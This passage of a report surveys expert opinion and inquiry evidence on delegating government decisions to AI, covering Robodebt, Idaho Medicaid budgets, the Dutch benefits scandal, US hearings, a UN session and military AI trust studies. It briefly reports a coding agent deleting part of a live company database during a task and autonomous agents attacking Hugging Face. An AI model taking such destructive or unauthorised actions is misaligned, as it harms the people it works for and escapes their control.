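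In the most direct warning about delegation, one expert feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents whose combined behaviour nobody had planned, and that people could not "just turn it off" to find the fault. This is the problem Wuttke and colleagues call dependency, on a much larger scale than one ministry. Another panellist linked delegation to the concentration of power. If people hand more and more decisions to tools from two companies, those companies gain influence over the decisions without any law granting it.

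Overreliance, a separate item, covers trusting AI too much, becoming emotionally dependent on it, and using it unsafely in critical situations. It ranked eighth among the panel's top concerns but only twentieth by severity.

Part of the explanation is that only the 111 experts who claimed knowledge of overreliance could rate its severity, while the whole panel could choose it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may stand out more, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't measure.

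The written comments give some support to the second suggestion. One expert who chose overreliance deliberately skipped risks that governments and companies would probably fix soon and looked for ones that would be hard to undo. This person wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing, making it extremely difficult to reverse once institutionalized", and that healthcare, education and governance would be most affected. On a scale of deaths and dollars over five years, a habit that takes longer to form and has no single moment of failure will score low.

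It also gives a low score to small harms that happen often. A panellist mentioned lawyers who had filed AI-invented material in court, which could easily cost $10,000 a case. An official who wrongly refuses someone a benefit because software recommended the refusal does about as much harm. Many such refusals would have to add up to a great deal of harm before an expert moved points to the top of the scale. According to another comment, these errors might increase as systems improve, because people stop being suspicious of a tool that is nearly always right and then miss its large mistakes.

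None of this shows that overreliance is really the eighth most serious risk. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. The five risks ranked most severe averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point scale.

### Harm compared with what?

The comments on discrimination and transparency are closer to the ordinary work of government. One expert gave a 70% chance of substantial harm from discrimination and a 30% chance of severe harm, reasoning that AI systems for hiring, credit, healthcare and criminal justice were spreading without adequate safeguards. With mitigations, the expert still gave severe harm a 20% chance. Another said biased systems were already influencing court risk assessments and organ allocation.

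A panellist who rated unequal performance asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. The study's instructions left this open. The panellist's example was a statistical estimate of kidney function that is less accurate for some groups of patients, so that fewer of them receive transplants. Abandoning the estimate might not help these patients if the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover. The same question arises for any automated public decision, because human officials also make biased and mistaken decisions. An expert who counts every wrongful refusal by a machine will rate the harm higher than one who subtracts the wrongful refusals a human would have made.

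Experts also disagreed about whether opacity is harmful in itself. One commented that doctors can't check or contest a recommendation they don't understand, so patients may receive the wrong care. Another rated lack of transparency as unlikely to cause harm, arguing that any damage should be counted under the risks that result from it, such as discrimination. But even when opacity causes no error, it matters to the person affected because it weakens any appeal they make.

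### Misalignment and weak regulation

Panellists put the chance of misalignment causing catastrophe at roughly 17% under business as usual and 9% with mitigations. Some doubted the idea of misalignment. One argued that an AI system has no goals of its own and that any harm comes from "human values imprinted into the model". Another replied with a story that had circulated on social media, in which a coding agent deleted part of a company's live database while carrying out a task. This expert argued that the system did something its users didn't want, whether or not we call that a goal, and wrote that the same mistake in a government database of airline passengers "would cause mayhem".

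The exchange matters for autonomous authority because the danger doesn't depend on what the system is like inside. A ministry needs to know whether the system may do something nobody asked for, and whether anyone can stop it in time. Another commenter expected many narrow systems, each optimising one thing such as profit or the running of a power grid, to cause a series of smaller failures. Automated government in the next few years is more likely to look like this than like a single superintelligent machine, though this would add less to the probability of catastrophe.

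"Governance failure" here means that rules and oversight fail to keep up with AI, not that AI fails in government. The panel put the chance that it leads to catastrophe under business as usual at about 14%. One expert estimated 40%, reasoning that weak regulation leads to racing and unsafe deployment, which then cause the damage. Another pointed to incentives, since a company that automates the whole economy stands to earn trillions of dollars, while most of the harm from losing control would fall on other people. These are arguments for governments to regulate AI, and they apply to a government's own systems only if some body can regulate the government.

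### Governments as regulators, users and targets

The panel scored seven kinds of actor on their responsibility for AI risks. Developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors", meaning those who make or enforce rules, received median scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 for most risks. Members of the public and others affected by AI decisions received 2 or 3, although the panel considered them among the most vulnerable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the study and concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough and that AI needs enforceable rules.

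One panellist rejected the high score for governance actors, arguing that holding them responsible for AI risks is like holding judges responsible for crimes, since governance actors' job is to make other people deal with the risk. The comparison assumes that the regulator and the regulated are separate. When New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development automates benefit reviews, it puts a system to use, which makes it a "deployer" in the study's terms, and the same state made the law that permits it. The study rates deployers and governance actors separately, so it doesn't cover how responsibility should work when a government is both.

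Experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors are to each risk. Public administration covers courts, police, prisons, social services and elected bodies, which includes nearly every office where delegation to AI is now under discussion. It was not among the three most vulnerable sectors overall, which were information, finance and national security (meaning the armed forces). The panel agreed that national security was highly or extremely vulnerable to dangerous capabilities and to weapons and cyberattacks. One expert saw it both as a target of AI-enabled attacks and as a place where AI failures could spread into international crises.

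Some experts considered public administration badly exposed to AI risks. One rated it extremely vulnerable to disinformation and surveillance, citing the growing politicisation and monitoring of career civil servants in the United States. Another expected that, because budgets are tight, governments would respond to AI's productivity gains by cutting junior posts and monitoring the remaining staff more closely.

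These ratings measure how vulnerable a sector is to AI risks. A welfare agency could be fairly safe itself and still pass serious risks on to its claimants.

### Will people keep control of decisions?

*The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports an older canvassing that asked about control more directly. In the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technologists, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists whether designers would, by 2035, build AI systems that let people "easily be in control" of most technology-assisted decisions that matter in their lives. Of the 540 who responded, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

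The reasons people gave are more useful than the percentages. This was a canvassing, so the split describes only those who replied. The wording also makes "no" more likely, because someone who expects people to keep control with some effort could reasonably say that it won't be easy. And the question covers all decisions relevant to people's lives, including everyday ones such as what to watch and which route to drive.

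Many pessimists thought the companies and governments behind these systems gain little by giving users control. Alejandro Pisanty, a professor of internet and information society in Mexico, named "enterprise and government" as the two obstacles and expected citizens to have very little influence over what the two agreed between them. Others blamed convenience. Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science, observed that people can override a search engine's default settings but almost never do. Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology, cited research showing that people who work with machines become lazy about supervising them and trust them too much. This tendency, called automation bias, can reduce a human in the loop to a formality.

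A third group of pessimists considered the systems too complex for ordinary users to direct, and sometimes too opaque even for their makers.

The optimists expected law, markets and professional standards to keep people in control. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted that laws would require human oversight and accountability, and that systems falling short would be shut down. Others argued that companies would have to respect users' choices to keep their customers. That argument is weaker for public services, because someone who dislikes how the benefits office uses AI can't take their claim to a competitor.

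Jon Lebkowsky, who runs a digital consultancy, expected AI to support important decisions without making them. He thought machines would never fully take over decisions that affect life and health and need "nuanced perception and judgment". His forecast doesn't account for decisions like New Zealand's benefit suspensions, where losing a payment can be serious for the recipient but checking whether a reply arrived by the deadline takes no judgement. Governments may automate such decisions first because they are simple, even when the consequences are serious.

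Some respondents disputed how the question was framed. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University said that society would keep delegating decisions to complex systems, as it already does to bureaucracies, and that the real issue was "which humans are in control" and whether they answer for failures. On that view, a welfare algorithm and a rulebook applied by clerks raise much the same problem.

### What elected officials think

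Few officials took part in the Delphi study, but *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The first wave came before the release of ChatGPT and the second after it, so both are now mainly of historical interest.

Opinion of AI became more negative between 2022 and 2023. In 2022, 37% of respondents expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans, it rose from 43% to 68%. Hatz and colleagues connect the change in opinion with ChatGPT but can't rule out other causes.

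Between 2025 and 2050, 83% of the officials expected AI to increase surveillance, 53% expected it to threaten American democracy, and 62% expected it to help innovation. As with the researchers' fear of authoritarian rulers, it is unclear whether the answers about surveillance and democracy were about AI that makes official decisions.

One question did concern a public decision, and 55% agreed that stricter requirements for the use of AI in judicial decisions would benefit the country. Fewer supported this than supported stricter data privacy rules (80%) or regulation to make deployed systems safe, robust and fair (72%). The result also doesn't show which requirements they wanted, since an official could have agreed in order to keep AI out of the courts or to allow it under proper conditions.

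Most of the officials (57%) thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, while 30% thought it likely. Yet some local governments were already bringing AI into city services, and Hatz and colleagues mention Boston and Santa Cruz County among those that had written policies for their own use of it. When asked whether they felt well enough informed to make such decisions, 52% of the officials said no and 30% said yes. Officials who feel uninformed but have to approve a new AI system will depend heavily on what the vendor or their own technical staff tell them.

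## What have experts told parliaments and public inquiries?

Parliaments, courts and public inquiries have heard more specific evidence about automated government than the surveys contain. An inquiry can order a ministry to hand over its emails and can ask the people who built a system to explain its decisions. The best-documented cases concern welfare and disability care. Most of the systems were much simpler than today's AI, which limits what we can learn about AI from them.

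### Robodebt in Australia

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover money from people it believed had been overpaid welfare. Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme used annual income from tax records. It divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. It then calculated a debt from the difference between this average and the income the person had reported while on benefits, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains.

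Suppose a woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight, which comes to $26,000 by the end of the year. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200 a fortnight.

| While she was on the benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
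|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | $600 | $200 |
| Benefit she received | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $400 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,200 |

She owes nothing, but the scheme would bill her for $5,200. The bill would be correct if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight and reported none of it.

The method therefore fails for people whose income varies, as it does for many people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, wrote an expert report on this for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. In Austaxpolicy, he explained that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He had warned about the problem in 2017, when, according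 to ANU Reporter, his reaction was that "they can't possibly have done that".

Estimates of the number of people affected differ. *Accountability and justice*, a report by an Australian Senate committee, counted about 433,000 people with $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims. APRA (2024), the country's financial regulator, reports that in 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled all debts that relied on averaging, and the prime minister at the time apologised.

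The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations in its July 2023 report. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Commissioner Catherine Holmes had expected to find out how such an unreliable method became policy, but she wrote in her preface, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that she was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. She also found that the automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

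UNSW Allens Hub (2023) and its partners, specialists in law and technology, gave the commission criteria for trustworthy automated systems and argued that applying them would have prevented the harm. This may be optimistic, because Whiteford saw the problem in 2017 without needing special criteria, and criteria only help if the people in charge want to know whether a scheme meets them.

Robodebt used a fixed calculation and no machine learning. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) points out that the algorithm was so simple that its harms were predictable from the start. Automated decisions are older than AI and range from a formula written into law to systems that learn from data, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*. So Robodebt doesn't show how often a learning system picks up bias, or whether anyone could trace the reasons for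 its decisions.

The scheme is still good evidence about delegation, because a more accurate model would not have made an unlawful debt lawful. It also passes the first of the three tests that Wuttke and colleagues propose, since anyone who saw the formula could work out what it did, yet it ran for about five years. It failed on contestability because people who disputed a debt often had to find payslips from years earlier, which moved the burden of proof from the state to the recipient. New Zealand's rule on missed deadlines also requires the recipient to act first, though it does not assign people income they never earned.

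### Home care in Idaho and Arkansas

An American case comes closer to machine learning. In Idaho, Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, covers home care for people with developmental disabilities as an alternative to living in an institution. An assessor examines each person once a year and enters the results into an automated system, which calculates a care budget. In 2012, people across the state learned that their budgets had dropped, some by more than 30%. Their lawyer described the case to the US Senate in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023).

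The state cut the budget of one of Eppink's clients from $52,000 to $34,000, although its own assessor had noted that the client would lose skills and independence with fewer services. When Eppink asked how the state had calculated the figures, its lawyers replied that the system was a trade secret. He sued, and a federal court ordered the state to disclose the system, which was a set of formulas in the hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet.

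A state employee had used statistical software to derive the formulas, which predicted each person's spending from their assessment results and past spending. More than two thirds of Idaho's records were wrong, incomplete, implausible or inconsistent with the agency's own systems, and one of the most populous regions was underrepresented. The court concluded that the formulas would never produce an adequate budget for about 15% of people, and ruled the system unconstitutional because it arbitrarily deprived people of their care budgets. Machine learning also finds patterns in past data, and it has the same weakness when the data is poor.

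Nobody at the agency could explain the cuts. Eppink told the senators that when his team questioned officials, each one named a colleague who might know, until the referrals led back to where they started.

Idaho also had staff who could correct the system, and they increased more than 60% of the automated budgets they reviewed. This figure may overstate the error rate, because staff may have mainly reviewed budgets that looked wrong or had drawn complaints. But it shows that human review made a difference. The court still held that the review wasn't enough, partly because the agency had no written criteria for raising a budget and many people needed a skilled advocate to get through the appeal.

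The class action represented about 4,000 people, according to the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that brought it. Winning it took more than 2,000 hours of legal work and over $40,000 for experts to reconstruct how the spreadsheet worked. Eppink mainly argued to the Senate that families in poverty can't be expected to police government software through decade-long lawsuits. The state then chose a new assessment whose publisher also wanted to keep its manual secret. Later in 2023 a federal judge again refused to let the state hide its decision-making procedures, the ACLU of Idaho reported.

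Arkansas made a similar change in 2016. Nurses had decided how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The state replaced their judgement with software that assigned people to levels of care based on a questionnaire, and many people lost hours. Legal aid lawyers showed in court that the software mishandled some conditions, including cerebral palsy. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule behind the system because the state had not properly notified and consulted the public. The ruling concerned how the state adopted the software, so an accurate system could have lost the same case.

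### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Of the cases here, only the Dutch one involved a system that learned from data. From 2013 the Dutch tax office used such a model to score applications for childcare benefits and send the riskiest ones to staff for checking. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the country's data protection authority found this discriminatory. Over several years, officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. They ordered many to repay all the money they had received, sometimes because of a small mistake on a form.

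The model was near the bottom of the scale of delegation because it only flagged people to check, and officials decided what to do next. But according to Amnesty International, those officials had to look for something wrong in an application without any information about why its score was high. An official in that position may well treat the score itself as evidence that something is wrong.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its findings as *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the next month. The committee criticised ministers, the tax office, parliament and the courts, which had for years upheld a very strict reading of the law. Many of the accusations came from investigations into whole childcare agencies, not from the model. The scandal is therefore strong evidence that a learning system can make an unjust policy worse, but weak evidence of how much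 harm such a system would do under a fair one.

### Two hearings in Washington

Witnesses at committee hearings often sound more hopeful than those at inquiries, because hearings usually consider what a government might do next, while inquiries examine systems that have already failed. Two congressional hearings were specifically about AI in government. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held one on 16 May 2023, which Gibson Dunn's *Oversight of AI* (2023) summarises. The other was on 5 June 2025, and its transcript is in the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

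| Witness | Background | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ho (Senate) | Law professor at Stanford | Better service, and the shortage of technical staff |
| Lynne Parker (Senate) | Former White House technology official | A chief AI officer in every agency |
| Ritchie Eppink (Senate) | Civil liberties lawyer | The rights of people affected |
| Jacob Siegel (Senate) | Writer | Censorship and social control |
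| Yll Bajraktari (House) | Head of a project on technology competition | Faster adoption, to keep ahead of China |
| Bhavin Shah (House) | Chief executive of an AI company | Efficiency, and easier sales to agencies |
| Linda Miller (House) | Co-founder of an AI company, former government auditor | Fraud detection and trial projects |
| Adam Thierer (House) | Researcher at a policy institute | Savings, and fewer state regulations |
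| Bruce Schneier (House) | Security technologist at Harvard | Data security and government power |

The fifth Senate witness was Taka Ariga, chief data scientist at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending.

*Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (Ho, 2023) provided the most concrete evidence of better service. The Social Security Administration can hear half a million or more disability appeals a year. In a pilot, it used AI to group similar cases so that staff could work through one area of law at a time. The agency reported that cases took 12% less time and that appeal judges sent 7.5% fewer of them back to the attorneys. These figures come from the agency's evaluation of its own project, but they measure both speed and quality. Another tool lets judges check their draft decisions for some 30 kinds of error.

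In both of Ho's examples, the system helps a person decide. When Senator Maggie Hassan asked about automating government jobs, he answered that AI should support federal workers rather than displace them, because a human needs to be in charge. Ho and Eppink therefore disagreed less than their opening statements suggest, since Ho described tools at the lowest step of the scale, while Eppink described a calculation that set people's budgets unless someone intervened. Ho also doubted that agencies were ready. His team had found that 88% of them failed to submit AI plans required by a presidential order, and fewer than 2% of new AI PhDs were going to work in government.

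Siegel said it was impossible to overstate the risk of the government using AI to suppress speech, and warned against copying China's model of social control. Rand Paul, the senior Republican on the committee, agreed, calling it "a mistake to concentrate on the technology and not the concentration of power". Both feared what officials could do with AI. An accurate and well-supervised system would not reduce that fear, and might increase it.

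At the House hearing, four of the five witnesses argued mainly for faster adoption. Shah said the city of Glendale had earned a 514% return on his company's AI assistant and saved 3,500 hours of staff time. Thierer cited a British trial in which civil servants gained two weeks of working time a year, and the consultancy Accenture's estimate that AI could be worth up to $532 billion a year to the US government by 2028. Shah sells the product he described, and the Accenture figure is a forecast. More importantly, the Glendale and British figures are about office work such as support requests and paperwork, so they are little help in judging whether software should rule on someone's claim.

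Miller's proposals came closer to real decisions. She told the committee that AI could search Medicare and Medicaid claims for suspicious patterns and find fraud. Robodebt also tried to find money that people shouldn't have received, by comparing records. The difference between the two depends on what happens after the software flags someone. Miller wanted people in the loop who are "trained, knowledgeable, and paying close attention", which excludes an official who merely approves the list. She said "Absolutely not" when asked whether AI alone could replace federal workers.

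Schneier was the only witness who spoke mainly about danger. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team created under President Trump, had been copying agencies' databases and processing them with AI. Schneier said that keeping people's data in separate agencies, each with its own rules, had protected them, and that using AI to reason across all of it was "a massive increase in government power". He also warned that foreign states could steal or corrupt the data, and that an AI system fed with bad data would make bad decisions. This last point agrees with the court's finding in Idaho. But most of his argument would hold even if AI made no decisions, because the power he described belongs to whoever controls the combined data.

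### How testimony differs from a survey

The balance of opinion at a hearing depends on who chooses the witnesses. Schneier (2025), in *Hearing on the Federal Government and AI*, wrote that the Democrats had asked him to talk about DOGE, while the other speakers mostly talked about "how cool AI was". The transcript lists him as the minority witness. With a Republican majority, the hearing had four witnesses in favour of faster adoption and one critic. A different majority could have reversed that ratio, so it doesn't show how many experts hold each view. The House Oversight Committee nevertheless wrote in its press release, *Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that "expert witnesses stressed the urgent need" for adoption.

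Organisations that aren't invited to testify can send a written statement. In *Our Statement to the House Oversight Committee*, researchers at Data & Society, a technology policy institute, argued that DOGE's access to sensitive data broke federal law and that democratic values should guide the adoption of AI.

Witnesses also have interests, which are often easier to see than an anonymous survey respondent's. Shah told the committee that his company had spent three and a half years and over $8.5 million on a federal security approval, then asked Congress to make buying AI easier. He has a reason to exaggerate the problem, but he also knows far more about it than an academic would. Eppink represents people who lost care. His account is more credible than a typical advocate's because the state could dispute it and a judge ruled after seeing both sides' evidence.

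The main advantage of testimony is that legislators can question the expert. Nobody could ask the specialists in the Delphi study whether "delegating key decisions" meant welfare offices or chatbots, but a senator could have asked Ho. The quality of the questions varies a great deal, however. Each House member had five minutes, and members spent part of the session arguing over whether to subpoena Elon Musk. When one member asked Miller whether AI could trace and recover pandemic spending, she said that it depended on the data and that she didn't think she was qualified to answer further. Her answer was useful because few surveys give experts a reason to say where their knowledge ends. Several other questions only invited a witness to repeat a point the member already agreed with.

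The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had much more time. It heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and received more than 10,000 exhibits, according to Tasmanian Times. Even so, the commission noted that direct evidence was often missing, so it relied heavily on emails and briefings written at the time. This breadth of evidence is a good reason to give an inquiry's findings more weight than a witness's opening statement. But the best evidence tends to arrive late, and the commission reported eight years after the scheme began.

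Governments seldom set up an inquiry into a system that works, so evidence from inquiries is biased toward failures. Four failures in welfare and care show how such systems can go wrong, but we can't calculate how likely the next system is to fail without knowing how many similar ones have run for years without serious trouble.

### Warnings at the United Nations

On 23 September 2026, the heads of three AI companies and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio addressed the UN Security Council, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). They spoke mostly about AI in general.

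Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned that terrorists could use AI to create biological weapons and that developers could lose control of their models. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he asked for common global standards for testing models against both dangers. His proposals concern how companies build and test models, not which decisions officials may hand to AI, although an uncontrollable model would also be a serious problem for a ministry that used it.

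Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, came somewhat closer to discussing delegation. He said that AI could outpace institutions and make decisions that people could no longer understand or control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also said there are "many things that AI cannot and should not automate", as quoted in Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). Almost everyone in this debate would accept that statement, because it leaves open whether those things include deciding benefit claims or bail applications.

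Altman also told the council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and that accountable governments must shape them. This was a view about who should govern AI, and someone could share it whether they wanted AI in every ministry or in none. However, his proposal depends on governments that answer to their citizens. Those governments would be less able to shape what the laboratories do if they came to rely on the same laboratories' systems for their own decisions.

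Altman had made a similar case to another congressional committee on the day of the Senate hearing on AI in government. He proposed a new agency that would license the most capable systems and could withdraw their licences, Gibson Dunn reports. Altman's hearing was also about regulating companies.

Concentration of power was the other common theme. Altman said that no person, company or country should be able to use the strongest models to impose its worldview on everyone else. Bengio told the council that governments should not accept the claim that companies "are trapped in a race", because the companies' own choices created the race. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face shares open AI models, argued that the world needs open-source AI to defend itself. Autonomous agents from OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face shortly before, and he said that the company had used AI in its defence,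 according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). Each of the three executives had a commercial interest in which rules governments choose. Their warnings about their own products should not be dismissed for that reason, but it is worth checking whether the remedies they propose would also hold back competitors.

The governments that responded spoke as regulators. Britain's foreign secretary said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and China's ambassador called for stronger rules and emergency procedures, Hürriyet Daily News reports. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and urged governments to build up their own expertise. Ho had asked the Senate for more government expertise three years earlier, arguing that a government can't govern AI it doesn't understand. He also argued that agencies need this expertise to judge the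 systems they use on their own citizens, a point that hardly came up at the Security Council.

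## What do experts say about AI and the use of force?

Expert surveys rarely cover AI in benefits offices or courts, but several cover AI in the armed forces. Because the use of force is a governmental power, these surveys address more directly than most what authority a machine should hold. Some of their questions are about building an AI weapon, and others are about trusting one or following its advice.

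### From advice to nuclear launch

Specialists in military AI distinguish between decision support, target selection, weapon release and nuclear launch.

In decision support, a system sorts information and people decide what to do with it. The main argument for decision support is speed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US military's Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets. With Maven, twenty people in a US Army corps performed about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Critics worry that officers who receive recommendations this quickly will pass them on without judging them.

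Target selection goes further, because the system proposes whom or what to attack. Israel used two such systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. Early reports said people had only seconds to check Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike. If so, the commanders chose the acceptable level of error, and a court or parliament could hold them responsible for it.

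Armed forces can also let the system decide when to fire a weapon, which gives it autonomous authority. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reviews the arguments. Some writers say that armed forces have a duty to use AI to reduce civilian deaths. Others fear that nobody will be responsible when such a weapon kills the wrong people, and argue that a machine can't morally weigh a mission against lives. Testing could show whether a weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, but not who should be held responsible for its mistakes.

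*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises what other scholars have argued about AI and nuclear weapons. James Johnson warns that AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide, and that opaque machine reasoning could make it harder for rivals to read each other's signals. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz found in an experiment that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. An enemy who doubts that a president would order retaliation has less reason to doubt that a machine set to retaliate would do so. Such a machine would also leave people less chance to stop a strike after a false alarm.

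These are the views of individual scholars. The surveys of researchers and officers described below didn't ask about nuclear launch.

### Researchers' views on military work

The 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers by Zhang and colleagues asked about three military uses of AI. Each respondent saw two, chosen at random, and rated their support for researchers in their country working on each, from -2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

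| Military use | Average answer | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | -1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | -0.3 | 20% |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

Researchers were therefore not against all work for the armed forces. On average they slightly favoured work on logistics.

In the survey, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out in the media or online. People don't always do what they say in a survey, but in 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, and Google did not renew the contract. Project Maven was a Pentagon computer-vision programme, and the Maven Smart System takes its name from it. Of the survey's respondents, 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it.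 If they thought of Project Maven as a tool for analysts, many of them objected to military AI far less autonomous than a weapon that fires by itself.

The questions were about researchers building these systems, not about whether a state should use them. Many respondents distrusted the military and might have refused to help it regardless of what the weapon could do. Lethal autonomous weapons also differ from logistics software because they kill people and because they act without approval, and the survey can't show which difference mattered more to respondents.

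### What officers trust

Lushenko's survey of American officers does separate the two. In October 2023, he asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine a large war in which the army adopts a new AI technology. Each officer read nine scenarios that varied at random in nine respects, including the system's purpose, its autonomy, its precision and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust in the system, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

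Officers' trust averaged 0.68 when people and the system shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Trust was also lower when people operated the system manually, so more human control did not always raise trust. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and the combination of strikes and full autonomy lowered trust by 0.12. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". International regulation raised trust, but it made no difference which other countries had the technology.

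Civilian deaths affected the officers' trust more than autonomy did. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with shared control, while going from almost no civilian deaths to the highest number in the scenarios lowered it by 0.31. This comparison depends partly on how extreme Lushenko made each option, but it suggests that these officers cared more about what a system does than about who gives the final approval. Their average trust under full autonomy was also above 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, although that average includes harmless uses such as relaying messages.

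Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers. They were a convenience sample and did not represent the US military, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Lushenko applies the results to strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but his scenarios described a new technology in a war that had already begun. Officers might be stricter about AI that advises on whether to start a war.

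A newer experiment tested how future officers use AI advice. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify a series of aircraft as friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After answering, the cadets usually received advice and could then change their answer. They were told the advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and it was sometimes wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

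The cadets showed little automation bias. Of all trials on the easier tasks with AI advice, they followed wrong advice in 3.9% and rejected correct advice in 44.4%. The public followed wrong advice in 9% and rejected correct advice about as often as the cadets. Looking only at trials where the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

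Rejecting good advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the abstract of another study, which found that people were reluctant to follow a military AI's advice, especially when many civilians might be harmed. Explaining the advice made them less reluctant.

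The West Point result is encouraging for human oversight, but cadets may have kept their answers because they were confident, not because they distrusted the AI. They also had no reason to become complacent, since the advice was often wrong. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more errors from complacency when a system was consistently accurate, as one of the Delphi panellists had feared.

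### War games with people and language models

Armed forces test plans and train staff with war games, in which people play the decision-makers in a crisis. Researchers have also given these roles to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) explains that models are attractive because planners can run far more simulations with them than with people alone. Models might later help leaders by predicting an adversary's moves or recommending actions.

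In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison between AI and human specialists. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, and each team advised the US president on a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first round, the teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI weapon. Whatever they recommended, the president then used the weapon, which misfired and caused Chinese casualties. In the second round, the teams planned what to do next. Three OpenAI models then played the same game by simulating whole teams, with 80 games for each version of the set-up.

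The players could choose from 21 actions across the two rounds. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 matched the humans on 10, and GPT-4o on 9. The more capable models were less like the experts on this measure. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically. Payne describes the models in this study as significantly more aggressive than the humans, which is a stronger claim than these mixed results support.

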